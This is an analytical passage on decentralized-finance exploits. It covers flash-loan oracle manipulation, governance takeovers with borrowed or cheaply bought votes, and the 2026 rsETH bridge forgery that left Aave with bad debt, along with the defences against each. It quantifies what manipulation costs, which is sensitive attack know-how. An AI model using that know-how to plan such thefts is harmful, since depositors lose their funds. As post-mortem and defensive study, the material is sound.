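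The drawback is that the average lags behind the current price. If a token falls steadily by 20% over half an hour, its 30-minute average falls by only 10%, so a lender that relies on the average values the token at 12.5% more than it is worth. With a loan-to-value limit of 75%, a borrower could borrow 84% of the collateral's true value. Averaging over a longer period makes manipulation harder but increases this error.

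Using several independent sources is another defence. If a contract takes the median of its sources, an attacker has to corrupt half of them or more. They also have to be hard to move, which bZx's two were not. To multiply the price in a constant-product pool by m, a trader has to pay in

a = x(√m − 1),

where x is the amount already in the pool. Uniswap's sUSD pool held only 880 ETH, and the formula gives about 540 ETH for the price change that took place there. A pool a hundred times as deep would have required 54,000 ETH. But someone with a flash loan may be able to borrow 54,000 ETH, so depth alone protects a price much better against a trader's own money than against a flash loan. That is a reason to combine deep markets with averages, or to use reporters who collect prices from outside the blockchain. Li, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of DeFi*, add that MakerDAO waits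 an hour before using a new price, so that people have time to react to an error.

The third defence is to test solvency after each trade and cancel the transaction if the collateral no longer covers the debt. On 15 February this would have reversed the whole transaction, including the flash loan, provided the test used a sound price. Just after bZx's order, Uniswap's pool quoted almost 330 ETH per WBTC. At that price the 51.35 WBTC would have been valued at nearly 17,000 ETH, and the position would have passed the test easily.

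Limits on slippage have the same weakness. Li and colleagues describe a September 2021 attack on the protocol Vee Finance that cost about $35 million. Vee Finance had relied on a single pool for its prices, and a false price got a trade past the slippage check.

### Do flash loans cause these attacks?

Saggers and colleagues write that flash loans allow attackers to "highly leverage their potential attacks" at no cost beyond gas. They are right about the cost, but the loan in both bZx attacks was only a source of money, which could have come from elsewhere. The attacker used 6,800 ETH ($1.8 million) of the 10,000 borrowed on 15 February, and 4,418 ETH ($1.25 million) of the 7,500 borrowed on 18 February. A trader who already had that much could have made the same trades, also in an atomic transaction that would cancel if it failed.

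In 2022, a trader on the exchange Mango Markets inflated the price of his collateral with his own money rather than a flash loan, and was later prosecuted. Li and colleagues list Vee Finance under price oracle failures, not flash loan attacks.

Qin and colleagues say that flash loans merely accelerate such attacks, but they also say that flash loans "democratize" them, which seems more important. In early 2020, many people could presumably write the necessary contract, but far fewer also had over $1 million in ether and were willing to use it for theft. With flash loans, attackers no longer needed that much ether of their own. Mandin says that some protocol flaws show up only when someone uses a very large sum. Before flash loans, a protocol with such a flaw might have survived for years because nobody with enough money had tried to exploit it.

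Many of the attacks probably would not have happened without flash loans, but they did not create the flaws. Even without flash loans, bZx would have been exposed to anyone with $1.25 million. Fixing the price source and the solvency test would have stopped both attacks, however they were funded.

The attackers could have made more. Qin and colleagues wrote a program that takes a known sequence of trades and finds the most profitable size for each. It ran in less than 13 milliseconds, and they calculated that better sizes would have raised the gains to $829,500 and $1.1 million. They checked this on a private copy of the blockchain. For the 18 February attack, the program's first answer required more computation than a block could hold at the time, so they had to use smaller sizes. The program did not find the sequences of trades, which is the difficult part. Researchers have since tested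 AI agents on that task.

### Harvest, Cream, Euler and Balancer

The attacks soon got bigger. Cao and colleagues list nine flash loan attacks from 2020, which took nearly $50 million in total. Five manipulated a price oracle and took almost four fifths of that money. Another two used reentrancy, in which a contract calls outside code before updating its own records, and that code calls the contract again while the records are still wrong.

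More than half of the 2020 total came from Harvest, whose vaults pooled deposits and invested them for a return. The vaults valued their holdings at current prices on Curve. On 26 October 2020 an attacker used a flash swap from Uniswap to push those prices down, bought vault shares cheaply, let the prices recover and sold the shares, repeating the cycle many times. Each round earned a small margin on a very large sum, so the borrowed money mattered a great deal. Cao and colleagues put the proceeds at $26.6 million and Li and colleagues at $24 million. In *So you want to use a price oracle*, samczsun (2020) puts the users' loss at $33 million and complains that many projects had repeated the mistake described a year earlier.

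Cream, a lending protocol, lost $130 million on 27 October 2021, according to Li and colleagues. It accepted vault shares as collateral and priced each one by dividing the vault's assets by the number of shares. The attacker bought shares, then gave assets to the vault. This doubled the price of every share without the attacker having to move any market price, and the attacker borrowed against the higher value. The largest Aave loan that Saggers and colleagues found was for $2.1 billion in the same month, which matches the sum the attacker borrowed from Aave. Hardly anyone has $2 billion in ether, so the argument that a rich trader could have done the same is weak here.

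In March 2023 Euler, another lending protocol, lost nearly $200 million, according to Coinage's *How Crypto 'Flash Loans' Are Making (And Losing) People Millions*. Like bZx, Euler had skipped a check. One of its functions let users give their collateral to the protocol's reserves without testing afterwards whether they could still cover their debt. The attacker built up a large loan, made it insolvent with such a gift, and liquidated it from another account at a steep discount. Flash loans provided the starting money, which Euler's own leverage multiplied. Over the following three weeks, after negotiations and a public offer of a reward for information, the attacker returned all the recoverable funds, although Euler had no way to force this through its code.

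A separate flash loan was not essential to the November 2025 attack on Balancer, an exchange protocol, because Balancer let users settle a whole batch of trades at the end, which served much the same purpose. The loss was $128 million across six blockchains, according to *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* by Immunefi, a company that runs reward programs for finding bugs. The attacker exploited a rounding error in certain pools that was tiny in any one trade, chaining many trades together until the pool's price was badly wrong. Several independent audits had missed the error, according to Blockport's *DeFi hacks dip but one bug drained $128M on six chains*.

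| Attack | Amount | What the protocol failed to check | Did flash loans matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, 2020 | $24–33 million | whether current prices were genuine | yes, for many thin margins |
| Cream, 2021 | $130 million | whether a gift had inflated a share's price | yes, because of the $2 billion required |
| Euler, 2023 | nearly $200 million, later returned | whether a user was still solvent after a gift | yes, as starting money |
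| Balancer, 2025 | $128 million | rounding errors that added up | little, if at all |

### From false prices to faulty logic

The fullest count of these attacks is a peer-reviewed study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarizes the study's data. Hall and Stieger scanned 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and identified 254 successful attacks on DeFi between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $6.568 billion. Attackers used flash loans in 72 of them, which accounted for $1.211 billion, or 18%, of the losses.

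Flash loans are less central to DeFi theft than their reputation suggests. In Hall and Stieger's cases, the average attack with a flash loan took about $17 million, compared with about $29 million for the other 182. Saggers and colleagues found a similar total for all thefts, at least $6.5 billion by 2023, and described flash loans as "often" at the centre. That description is fair by number of attacks, since flash loans featured in 28% of Hall and Stieger's cases.

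Hall and Stieger sorted the 72 attacks into 14 types and grouped these by whether they manipulate a price or exploit an error in a protocol's logic. Logic errors accounted for 28% of flash loan losses up to January 2022 and for 55% from February 2022 to July 2024. Chowdhary points out that better price feeds do not prevent attacks that exploit logic errors.

The direction of this change is believable, but the 55% figure is less reliable. It measures money lost, and attacks of $10 million or more caused over 88% of the losses. Two attacks in the later period, one on Euler and one on the stablecoin project Beanstalk through its voting system, took about $378 million, nearly a third of the total. The two groups also overlap. The bZx attack of 15 February needed both an error in the code and a distorted market, so assigning it to either group requires judgment.

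Hall and Stieger call the attacks significant "but not existential". In all but one of the half-years they studied, losses stayed at or below 0.5% of the total value of flash loans. This comparison makes the losses look small because the value borrowed measures turnover, which counts the same money each time it is borrowed. A depositor would want to know the losses as a share of deposits.

Immunefi's figures cover 460 incidents through the end of 2025. Flash loan attacks caused 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 and under 1% in 2025. Immunefi credits the decline to time-weighted prices, better oracles and protection against reentrancy. Errors in protocol logic made up 89% of losses in 2025.

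Attackers were still using flash loans despite the fall to under 1%. Chowdhary puts the loss from a single flash loan attack on the exchange Bunni at $8.4 million, which is 1.2% of that year's total losses of $680 million. Bunni closed because it could not afford to relaunch securely. Zealynx's *Flash loan attacks* describes a much larger loss, $223 million, at the exchange Cetus in May 2025. Cetus's code mishandled a number too large for it to store, and the attacker used flash-borrowed money to profit from the error. Immunefi seems to classify attacks by the flaw rather than by the source of the money. If so, the defences developed after bZx have made one kind of flaw rare, but flash loans still fund attacks on others.

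Small lending protocols also remain exposed. In November 2026, about $308,000 left a reserve of MORE, a protocol on the Flow blockchain, according to EconoTimes' *MORE's Wrapped Flow (WFLOW) Reserve Loses About $308,000 in Exploit* (2026). The security firm Blockaid linked the withdrawals to a position that was liquidated after a flash loan, leaving a debt without enough collateral.

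## Votes obtained with borrowed money: the Beanstalk attack of 2022

The bZx attackers used borrowed money to distort prices. Attackers can also use it to win governance votes, and in some protocols winning a vote is enough to move every deposit.

Protocols with a governance token usually give holders one vote per token, and the voters are collectively called a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). A proposal can contain code as well as text. If it passes, the protocol's contracts run that code with their own access to the funds, without needing approval from a director or trustee.

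The contract that counts the votes must determine how many each account has. The simplest method is to look up what the account holds at that moment. Stephens points out in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* that this method can't distinguish a long-term holder from someone who has had the money for a few seconds.

Suppose all other accounts have S votes between them and a proposal needs a share q of the total. A newcomer can pass it alone with

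n = S · q/(1 − q)

votes. That is as many as everyone else combined if the threshold is one half, twice as many if it is two thirds, and nine times as many if it is 90%. A high threshold deters someone who has to buy the votes. It does much less against a flash loan, as long as the borrower can get the money back out in time.

### Two proposals and a one-day wait

Beanstalk, an Ethereum protocol, issued a stablecoin called Bean. Bean had no collateral and relied on lenders to keep its price at a dollar. The protocol started in August 2021 with 100 Beans, and by the following April all the Beans in existence had a market value of about $100 million. Users received votes for depositing Beans, or shares in trading pools that contained Beans, in a contract called the Silo. New deposits created new votes, so an attacker did not have to borrow existing voting tokens. They could borrow ordinary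 stablecoins instead, because anyone could exchange those for pool shares that the Silo accepted.

An ordinary proposal took effect after its voting period had closed. An emergency route, meant for urgent repairs, let anyone execute a proposal as soon as it was 24 hours old and had two thirds of the votes.

Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the project's developers, gives the time of the attack as about 12:24 UTC on 17 April 2022. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, an analysis by a security firm, traces the individual transfers. Together with Stephens's account of the proposals, they give this sequence:

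1. On 16 April the attacker deposited some Beans, which gave the account enough votes to submit proposals, and filed two. One was a $250,000 donation to Ukraine. The other would transfer the Silo's assets to the attacker.
2. The attacker waited 24 hours.
3. In a single transaction on 17 April, the attacker took flash loans of $1 billion in three stablecoins, plus 32 million Beans and 11.6 million LUSD, another dollar stablecoin.
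4. The attacker exchanged these for pool shares, deposited the shares in the Silo and voted, which gave the harmful proposal more than 78% of the votes.
5. The attacker used the emergency route to execute the proposal, which sent the Silo's assets to the attacker.
6. The attacker converted pool shares back into stablecoins, repaid the loans and kept 24,830 ETH.

The one-day wait was supposed to give people time to object, but the harmful proposal had almost no support during it because the attacker did not yet have the votes. Readers also couldn't check what the proposal would do, because it referred to an address that did not yet contain any code. Stephens thinks automated monitoring could have caught the attack during the wait, though Veridise sells such monitoring.

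Restricting withdrawals would not have kept the borrowed money in the Silo. According to CertiK's figures, the proposal moved out the attacker's own deposit along with the other assets, so the attacker got back the money needed for repayment.

A higher threshold would have been a weak defence too. With 78% of the votes, the attacker had about 3.5 times as many as everyone else combined. Reaching 90% would have required nine times as many, or loans of roughly $2.6 billion. The attack on Cream six months earlier had used a loan of over $2 billion.

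Beanstalk's developers admitted, in a summary quoted by The Paypers, that the protocol "did not use a flash loan resistant measure" of voting support. An outside firm had audited the contracts, but said afterwards that it had finished before the developers introduced the flaw.

### Where the $182 million went

*Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) gives the amount that most reports of the attack use, but the attacker ended up with only about $76 million. Stephens attributes the difference to loan repayments, fees and slippage, but CertiK's token amounts do not support this. The attacker brought in the borrowed money and took it out again, so repaying it cost depositors nothing, and the loan fees came to only about $1 million.

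Most of the difference consists of Beans. The table subtracts the attacker's own deposit from what left the Silo, and values Beans and shares in the stablecoin pools at a dollar each, their approximate price before the attack:

| Taken from other depositors | Other assets | Beans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans deposited directly | $0 | $36 million | $36 million |
| Shares in a pool of Beans and ether | $33 million | $33 million | $66 million |
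| Shares in pools of Beans and other stablecoins | $44 million | $37 million | $81 million |
| **Total** | **$77 million** | **$106 million** | **$183 million** |

(The $37 million is what remains after subtracting the stablecoins the attacker got out, so it also includes the loan fees.)

The $77 million matches Beanstalk Farms' figure for stolen assets other than Beans. The attacker made the donation to Ukraine, lost a little converting stablecoins to ether, and was left with $76 million.

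The attacker also had about 36 million Beans, which CertiK valued at a dollar each to calculate a profit of $112 million. The price of a Bean fell to $0.22 after the attack, and the developers later destroyed the attacker's Beans. Most of the other Beans stayed in the trading pools, because the attacker withdrew only the other asset from the stablecoin pools. Depositors lost $182 million at the previous day's prices, but they could not all have sold their Beans for a dollar, because those pools held only about $77 million in other assets.

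Beanstalk's developers offered a $1.8 million reward for the return of 90% of the money. By then the money was out of reach because, three hours after the attack, the attacker had sent the ether through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from. In May, Beanstalk Farms (2022) announced a plan to replace the stolen assets by borrowing $77 million from new lenders at an interest rate that started at 500% and fell over time.

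### A warning from MakerDAO

BProtocol, an Israeli start-up, had used a flash loan to vote 18 months earlier. It wanted permission to read the price oracle of MakerDAO, the issuer of Dai, and submitted a proposal on 23 October 2020, according to The Block's *MakerDAO issues warning after a flash loan is used*. Three days later it used a flash loan from dYdX to obtain about 13,000 MKR, Maker's governance token, through Aave. The tokens were worth about $7 million, and CoinDesk reports that voting with them sped up the result BProtocol wanted.

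BProtocol took no money from Maker, but the same method could have passed a harmful proposal. Maker's voters responded within days. According to MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions*, they extended the delay between approving a proposal and activating it from 12 hours to 72. They also removed the authority of two emergency modules, one that could freeze the price oracles and one that could stop liquidations. An attacker with enough votes could have used either module against the protocol, though both might also have helped in a real emergency.

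The underlying weakness was in the voting contract. Voters had to lock MKR in it, but MakerDAO noted that they could withdraw the tokens immediately. In December 2020, MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* put a replacement to the vote. The new contract stops voters from locking and withdrawing tokens in the same block, so a flash borrower who votes can't repay the loan. Maker's successor, Sky, later commissioned another voting contract, which ChainSecurity's *Sky Chief Audit* (2025) describes as adjusting the flash loan protection rather than removing it.

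Maker had been less exposed than Beanstalk in one respect, because BProtocol could use only MKR that was available to borrow, while Beanstalk created votes for anyone who brought in stablecoins.

### Snapshots, locks, delays and vetoes

A snapshot records how many tokens each account held at an earlier block, usually at or just before the start of voting. The contract counts those balances instead of current ones. Tokens borrowed through a flash loan don't appear in a snapshot because the borrower returns them by the end of the transaction. Stephens adds that all votes on a proposal must use the same block. Otherwise, one person could vote with some tokens, pass them to another account and vote with them again.

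Snapshots don't slow decisions much, but they exclude people who buy tokens after the recorded block. They also let someone who has since sold every token vote with nothing at stake. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing Security and Liquidity* that many protocols collect votes off the blockchain to save gas. This can make voters dependent on whoever prepares the snapshot.

Another defence is to require voters to lock up their tokens. On Curve, holders lock tokens for up to four years, and their votes depend on the amount and the time remaining:

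votes = tokens locked × years remaining / 4.

Someone who locks 1,000 tokens for a year starts with 250 votes and has 125 after six months. A flash borrower can't use this system, because the tokens would still be locked when the loan was due. Wango and colleagues found no record of a successful flash loan attack on Curve's governance. However, voters can't sell their locked tokens if they change their minds about the protocol, and control tends to pass to the few large holders who can leave their tokens locked.

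With a delay between approval and execution, borrowed votes may still pass a proposal, but people have time to remove it before it takes effect. This only helps if somebody notices the proposal, understands it and has the power to stop it. Stephens gives the example of Tornado Cash, whose governance an attacker captured in May 2023 with a proposal that looked routine. The proposal's code was public, but it contained a mechanism that, after the vote, changed what the proposal did.

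Delays also hold up legitimate repairs. Under Maker's 72-hour delay, an attacker could keep taking depositors' money through a bug while the fix waits. Beanstalk had an emergency route to avoid such waits, and its attacker used that route to bypass the slower procedure. A protocol could limit its fast route to pausing withdrawals or new loans and require the full delay for anything that moves funds. An attacker might then be able to interrupt the service but not take its funds.

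Some protocols let selected people or depositors veto decisions. After the attack, Beanstalk stopped executing votes automatically and gave control to a wallet shared by nine community members and contributors, who were to carry out the results of votes held off the blockchain. The developers described this arrangement as temporary. Such a group can refuse to execute a theft, but it can also refuse a legitimate decision, so users have to trust its members. A depositor veto leaves the decision open to more people, but it requires depositors to pay attention.

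### Weighting votes by past holdings

Wango and colleagues propose combining snapshots with a reward for holding tokens longer. The protocol records balances at several blocks and gives each record a weight. An account's votes are

p = w₀t₀ + w₁t₁ + … + wₘtₘ,

where t₀ is its balance in the oldest snapshot, tₘ its balance in the newest, and the w's are weights that the community or a central party chooses.

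One of their examples uses the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, from oldest to newest. A holder who has had 1,000 tokens throughout gets 1,200 votes. Someone who bought 10,000 tokens just before the last snapshot gets only 1,000, and a flash borrower gets none. (The weights add up to 1.2 instead of 1, which makes no difference to the outcome if everyone uses the same ones.)

The proposal has barely been tested. Wango and colleagues ran no simulation and used no voting data. They reasoned about how the rule would have worked in past incidents, but UPCX, a protocol that lost $70 million in April 2025, is a poor example because the attacker had taken over an administrator's wallet, so no voting rule would have helped. They also say that Beanstalk used snapshot voting, but CertiK and Stephens both show that it counted current deposits.

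Weighting balances from several snapshots would still protect against flash loans, but an ordinary snapshot already does that. The extra protection is against people who hold tokens for a few hours or days, and its size depends entirely on the weights and the time between snapshots. Wango and colleagues leave the choice of weights to future work, but they suggest giving recent balances more weight to encourage trading, which would give up much of that protection. The number of stored balances also grows with the number of snapshots and accounts, which could be expensive on a blockchain.

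### What a snapshot can't detect

A snapshot records who held the tokens at a certain block, but not why they held them or for how long. Someone can buy tokens the day before, or borrow them from a lending pool against collateral and keep them until the block has passed. At 10% a year, borrowing $10 million of tokens for a day costs about $2,700. The borrower owes tokens, not dollars, and so loses nothing if the token's price collapses.

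But the borrower needs over $13 million in collateral at a loan-to-value limit of 75%. An attacker therefore needs money again when a protocol uses snapshots, though in some protocols a majority of the votes costs very little.

### Term Finance: half an ether for control

On 23 August 2026 an attacker took about $8.5 million from vaults run by Term Finance, a lending protocol on Ethereum. The attacker did not use a flash loan, though The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) mentions flash loans as a common source of governance attacks. *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, by Nexus Mutual, a company that covers losses in DeFi, shows that the attacker bought the votes and held them for days.

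Term's depositors had to convert their vault shares into a separate voting token before they could vote, and almost nobody did. In the ether vault, one account had all the votes, with 0.05 shares. On 17 August the attacker spent 0.5 ETH on shares and converted them, gaining 90.66% of the votes. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* puts the cost at $951, though it would be about $1,200 at the price The Block used for the stolen ether. Four days later the attacker put $5 into each of five other vaults and had every vote in them. Nexus Mutual's headline figure of less than $30 covers only those five vaults, but most of the stolen money came from the ether vault.

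At Term, approved changes had to wait seven days, and depositors could vote to veto them. But nobody had taken part in five earlier veto votes. The attacker titled the proposals to look like routine vetoes, and the first proposal's code began by setting the delay to zero. According to *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026), nobody has publicly explained whether Term meant to let voters switch off their own safeguard. A safer design would apply the full delay to any proposal to shorten it.

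The proposals were open for days before the theft, so depositors could have stopped it cheaply. The largest depositor in the ether vault converted 2,837 shares into votes, nearly 6,000 times as many as the attacker had, but more than an hour after the theft. Other late conversions prevented some further losses.

A snapshot taken on 18 August would have recorded the attacker's majority as genuine. A stricter turnout rule would have helped more. Term required 5% turnout but measured it against the voting tokens rather than all deposits, so a single vote could be enough. If it had counted all deposits, the attacker would have needed at least 142 ETH in the ether vault, or over $340,000. The attack would still have been profitable, but it would have put that money at risk, and the larger deposit would have been easier to notice.

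Other attackers bought cheap votes in 2026. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode, which left its governance token cheap while applications still held users' money.

| Target | How the attacker got the votes | Cost of the votes | Amount at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, 2022 | flash loans | about $1 million in fees | $182 million lost, including Beans |
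| Moonwell, 2026 | bought tokens | $1,800 | $1.08 million threatened |
| Term Finance, 2026 | bought vault shares | about $1,000 | $8.5 million taken |
| Neutron, 2026 | bought tokens | $20,200 | $9.5 million exposed, $1.8 million taken |

In October, EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* reported a similar case at another lending protocol, where about $1 million in collateral was removed after a last-minute vote.

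Flash loans mattered at Beanstalk because a majority of the votes cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At Term, the attacker could buy a majority with a small amount of their own money. Protecting a protocol like Term requires keeping the cost of a majority well above the amount a majority can take, which is hard when few depositors vote or the token has lost most of its value.

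## Loans against unbacked collateral: the Kelp and Aave losses of 2026

A loan against collateral has no due date, so a borrower who never meant to repay can keep the money. The lender is safe only if the collateral is worth the value the lending contract assigns it. In April 2026 an attacker borrowed about $193 million from Aave against stolen tokens, without distorting a market price or winning a vote.

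### A forged message and 116,500 tokens

The tokens were rsETH, which the Kelp protocol issues to users as claims on the ether it stakes for them. To make rsETH usable on other networks, Kelp relied on a bridge, which locks tokens in a contract on Ethereum and issues copies elsewhere. Every copy should have a locked token behind it. On 18 April the bridge accepted a forged message and released 116,500 locked rsETH to the attacker, although nobody had given up any copies in return.

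According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), the attacker spread the tokens across seven addresses within minutes and deposited 89,567 of them on Aave. The attacker then borrowed 82,650 WETH (ether in token form) and 821 wstETH (another staked ether token) against them. Some of the remaining rsETH went to Compound.

| Attacker's positions on Aave | Ethereum | Arbitrum | Total |
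|---|---|---|---|
| rsETH deposited | 53,400 | 36,167 | 89,567 |
| Value at Aave's price | $132 million | $89 million | $221 million |
| Amount borrowed | $122 million | $71 million | $193 million |

Aave began freezing its rsETH markets about 85 minutes after the bridge released the tokens. The freeze stopped new loans against rsETH, but the attacker already had the ether.

### Why the attacker borrowed instead of selling

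A sale would have had to go through trading pools, where large orders get poor prices. Under the constant-product rule, selling $221 million of rsETH for $193 million requires a pool holding about $1.5 billion of ether. In a pool with $50 million of ether, the same sale would have brought in $41 million. Pools that concentrate their deposits around the current price can give better prices, but only until those deposits run out.

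A lending contract values every token of collateral at the same price, up to the protocol's cap. Borrowing against the token does not change its market price, so the attacker's later loans got the same valuation as the earlier ones. The cap did not stop the attacker, since one angry depositor in Aave's forum put it at 530,000 rsETH, when the total supply was about 630,000.

The attacker also had little time. Kelp froze the receiving address soon enough to stop a second release of 40,000 rsETH, and it might have found a way to block the first batch too. WETH is much easier to sell than rsETH, and Kelp does not control it.

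Default was the obvious plan for the attacker, whose addresses had no reputation to protect. To the attacker, the collateral was worth only what it could have been sold for. If that was $41 million, defaulting on $193 million of debt gained $152 million. Repaying would have meant giving up ether to get stolen tokens back. In the largest position, the debt was 92.5% of the collateral, which left almost no room before liquidation. That would worry an honest borrower, but the attacker had nothing to lose from liquidation.

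The loans were healthy by Aave's own measure, though. Thompson (2026), in *How the rsETH Bridge Exploit Tested Aave’s Solvency*, attributes this to the price oracle, which kept valuing rsETH as if every token were still backed. The health factor therefore stayed above 1, so no one could liquidate the positions.

### Two estimates of the bad debt

After the theft, people on other networks held claims to 152,577 rsETH. The 40,373 tokens that Kelp had recovered backed some of these claims. Claims to the other 112,204 rsETH, worth about $277 million at Aave's price, were unbacked.

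It wasn't clear whose tokens those were. The attacker's rsETH was genuine, because it came from the contract that had held it as backing for the copies. Kelp had to decide who would bear the loss, and two days after the attack it had not announced a decision. Aave therefore modelled how two possible decisions would affect 119 borrowing positions.

In the first, all holders share the loss, wherever their tokens are. The fall in value is the unbacked amount divided by the original supply plus the unbacked amount:

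112,204 / (629,689 + 112,204) = 15.1%.

In the second, rsETH on Ethereum keeps its full value and only the copies suffer. They fall by

1 − 40,373/152,577 = 73.5%.

| | Everyone shares the loss | Only the copies lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Total bad debt | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Share of WETH deposits lost on Ethereum | 1.5% | none |
| Share lost on Arbitrum | 3.1% | 26.7% |
| Share lost on Base | 3.0% | 23.3% |
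| Share lost on Mantle | 9.5% | 71.4% |

The same shortfall in the bridge produces nearly twice as much bad debt in the second case because fewer borrowers share the loss. Each borrower's own stake absorbs the first part of their loss before any of it becomes bad debt, and many more stakes do this when the loss is spread over all rsETH.

How much protection this gives depends on how much Aave lets people borrow. Robby Greenfield put the limit for rsETH at 93% in a reply to TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update*, a proposal to Aave's token holders for paying part of the loss. Greenfield thought 50% would have been the most that was justified, because the token depended on a weak bridge. For every $100 of rsETH that someone had pledged, leaving aside liquidation bonuses, the two cases give:

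| Debt per $100 of rsETH | Bad debt after a 15.1% fall | Bad debt after a 73.5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| $93 | $8.10 | $66.50 |
| $75 | none | $48.50 |
| $50 | none | $23.50 |

A 93% limit makes some sense if ordinary price changes are the only danger, because the prices of staked ether and ether usually move together, but none if the backing can disappear in a single transaction. Even the 50% limit would have let the attacker borrow $110 million against the tokens deposited on Aave, so a lower limit would have reduced the theft but not removed the reason for it.

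The attacker's own loans account for little of either estimate. The 15.1% fall would leave the eight positions in Aave's report about $15 million short. In the second case they would be about $47 million short, all of it on Arbitrum, while the $122 million borrowed on Ethereum would stay fully covered. The rest of the bad debt would have come from other people's loans, because stealing the backing damaged every loan against rsETH with little spare collateral. Much of it would probably have come from borrowers who had looped rsETH to earn a multiple of the staking yield.

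### How bad debt reaches depositors

A depositor in a lending pool owns a share of its assets, most of which are loans. Suppose people have deposited $100 million, of which $90 million is on loan and $10 million is idle. If $20 million of the loans is worthless, the pool has $80 million to meet $100 million of claims. Writing down every deposit equally would leave each depositor with 80 cents on the dollar. Without a write-down, the first depositors to withdraw get the idle $10 million at full value. Those who remain have $90 million of claims on $70 million of good loans, or about 78 cents on the dollar.

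Depositors therefore do better to withdraw early, even if they think the protocol will probably cover the loss. Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) puts the run on Aave at $10 billion. By 20 April borrowers had taken out almost all the WETH on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Linea and Mantle, leaving less than $20 idle in each pool. Even depositors who had never used rsETH could not withdraw their ether.

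Aave cut the high interest rates that should have pushed borrowers to repay the empty pools. On four of the smaller networks, the rate for a fully lent WETH pool fell from between 8.5% and 10.5% to 3%. The higher rates would have ruined the loopers. Someone with ten times leverage and a staking yield of 3% loses 46.5% a year when borrowing at 8.5%, and earns 3% a year when borrowing at 3%. The cut made a wave of failing loans less likely, but it also removed a reason for borrowers to repay the money depositors were waiting for.

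Empty pools also threatened loans that had nothing to do with rsETH. A liquidator who seizes WETH collateral normally withdraws it from the pool. If the pool has no WETH, the liquidator can take only a claim on it, which is a serious problem if they have a flash loan to repay. Aave calculated that a 30% fall in ether's price would have exposed borrowers with $217 million of stablecoin and other non-ether debt on Ethereum to liquidation. A 50% fall would have raised this to $940 million and left about $101 million of bad debt. Ether did not fall that far while the pools were empty.

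Umbrella was meant to absorb bad debt before it reached other depositors. People stake their deposits in it for extra income and agree to lose them if a pool has a shortfall. It held 23,507 WETH, worth $54 million, but covered only Aave's main market on Ethereum, so it would have paid nothing in the second case, where all the bad debt falls on other networks.

About 80% of the staked WETH had already started the 20-day wait for withdrawal. The report recommended pausing Umbrella, which would have stopped stakers from withdrawing but also switched off the automatic payout. Several forum members objected that the published terms promised cover without a vote or manual decision. They had a point, because insurance is worth less if its operator can suspend it during a claim. Others argued that stakers shouldn't cover losses from a bridge that Aave did not run.

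Depositors also disagreed sharply about Kelp's decision. Some wanted users of the other networks to bear the loss because they had accepted the risk of a bridge. A large depositor on Arbitrum replied that they had moved their ether there through the official Arbitrum bridge and had never used rsETH. Another member said Kelp's documentation gave every rsETH holder an equal claim on the staked ether. If that reading is correct, only the first of Aave's two cases was proper. Neither decision would have spared the Arbitrum depositor, who had lent to a shared pool and so depended on every kind of collateral Aave accepted there.

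### Who paid for it

Kelp never had to choose between the two cases, because others filled the hole. A coalition called DeFi United set out to put enough ether behind rsETH to restore its full value. TokenLogic, a firm that works for Aave's DAO, did the sums on 24 April:

| | ETH |
|---|---|
| Missing backing, after Kelp's recovery | 120,015 |
| Ether frozen on Arbitrum | −30,766 |
| Surplus from the attacker's collateral on Aave | −12,323 |
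| Surplus from the attacker's collateral on Compound | −1,845 |
| **Left to raise** | **75,081** |

The surpluses would come from the attacker's deposits, which would be worth more than the debts against them once rsETH had its full backing again. Seizing the deposits would then repay the pools and leave the excess for the fund.

By that date companies and individuals had promised 14,570 ETH, and Mantle, whose network faced the largest proportional losses, had offered to lend up to 30,000 ETH. TokenLogic asked Aave's token holders for another 25,000 ETH, worth about $58 million. That was nearly a third of the DAO's treasury and almost all of its ether. The proposal also allowed Aave to borrow against its future revenue.

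Greenfield accepted the arithmetic but wanted Aave to adopt binding rules on collateral before it released any money. One reply objected that the rescue should come first, which was a strong argument because depositors could not withdraw their money. Greenfield agreed that the reform could run alongside the rescue if it had a budget and deadlines. Another member feared that the attackers would wait for the pools to fill and then strike again. Bloomberg reported a more general worry about moral hazard, that lenders and protocols may take more risk if they expect a rescue.

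The fund had secured over $300 million by 30 April, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) by the law firm Travers Smith. At the prices in Aave's report, that is about 130,000 ETH, enough to replace all the missing backing without waiting for the frozen ether or the attacker's collateral.

The attacker's loans still counted as healthy under the rules in Aave's contracts, so nobody could liquidate them. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* describes how Aave's token holders voted to set a false price for rsETH temporarily. This pushed the attacker's positions into deficit and let Aave take the collateral. ForkLog's *Aave Liquidates Hacker Kelp's Positions* (2026) quotes Aave's announcement of 6 May that the liquidations on Ethereum and Arbitrum were complete and had affected no other users. Aave later let people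 borrow against WETH again on all the networks where it had stopped them, according to The Defiant's *Aave Restores WETH LTV Ratios Across Multiple Networks*.

Depositors therefore seem to have avoided a write-down, though many of them could not withdraw for days or weeks. Donors, Mantle and Aave's treasury covered the gap. The final cost depends partly on the ether frozen on Arbitrum, then worth about $71 million. Creditors with US court judgments against North Korea claimed it because investigators had linked the theft to North Korean hackers. In May a court allowed a vote on sending the ether to Aave, but The Defiant reported that the ruling left open whether the creditors could still collect it.

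If all the frozen ether came from the Aave loans, the attacker still kept about $122 million from them. That money is net capital because the attacker will never repay the debt.

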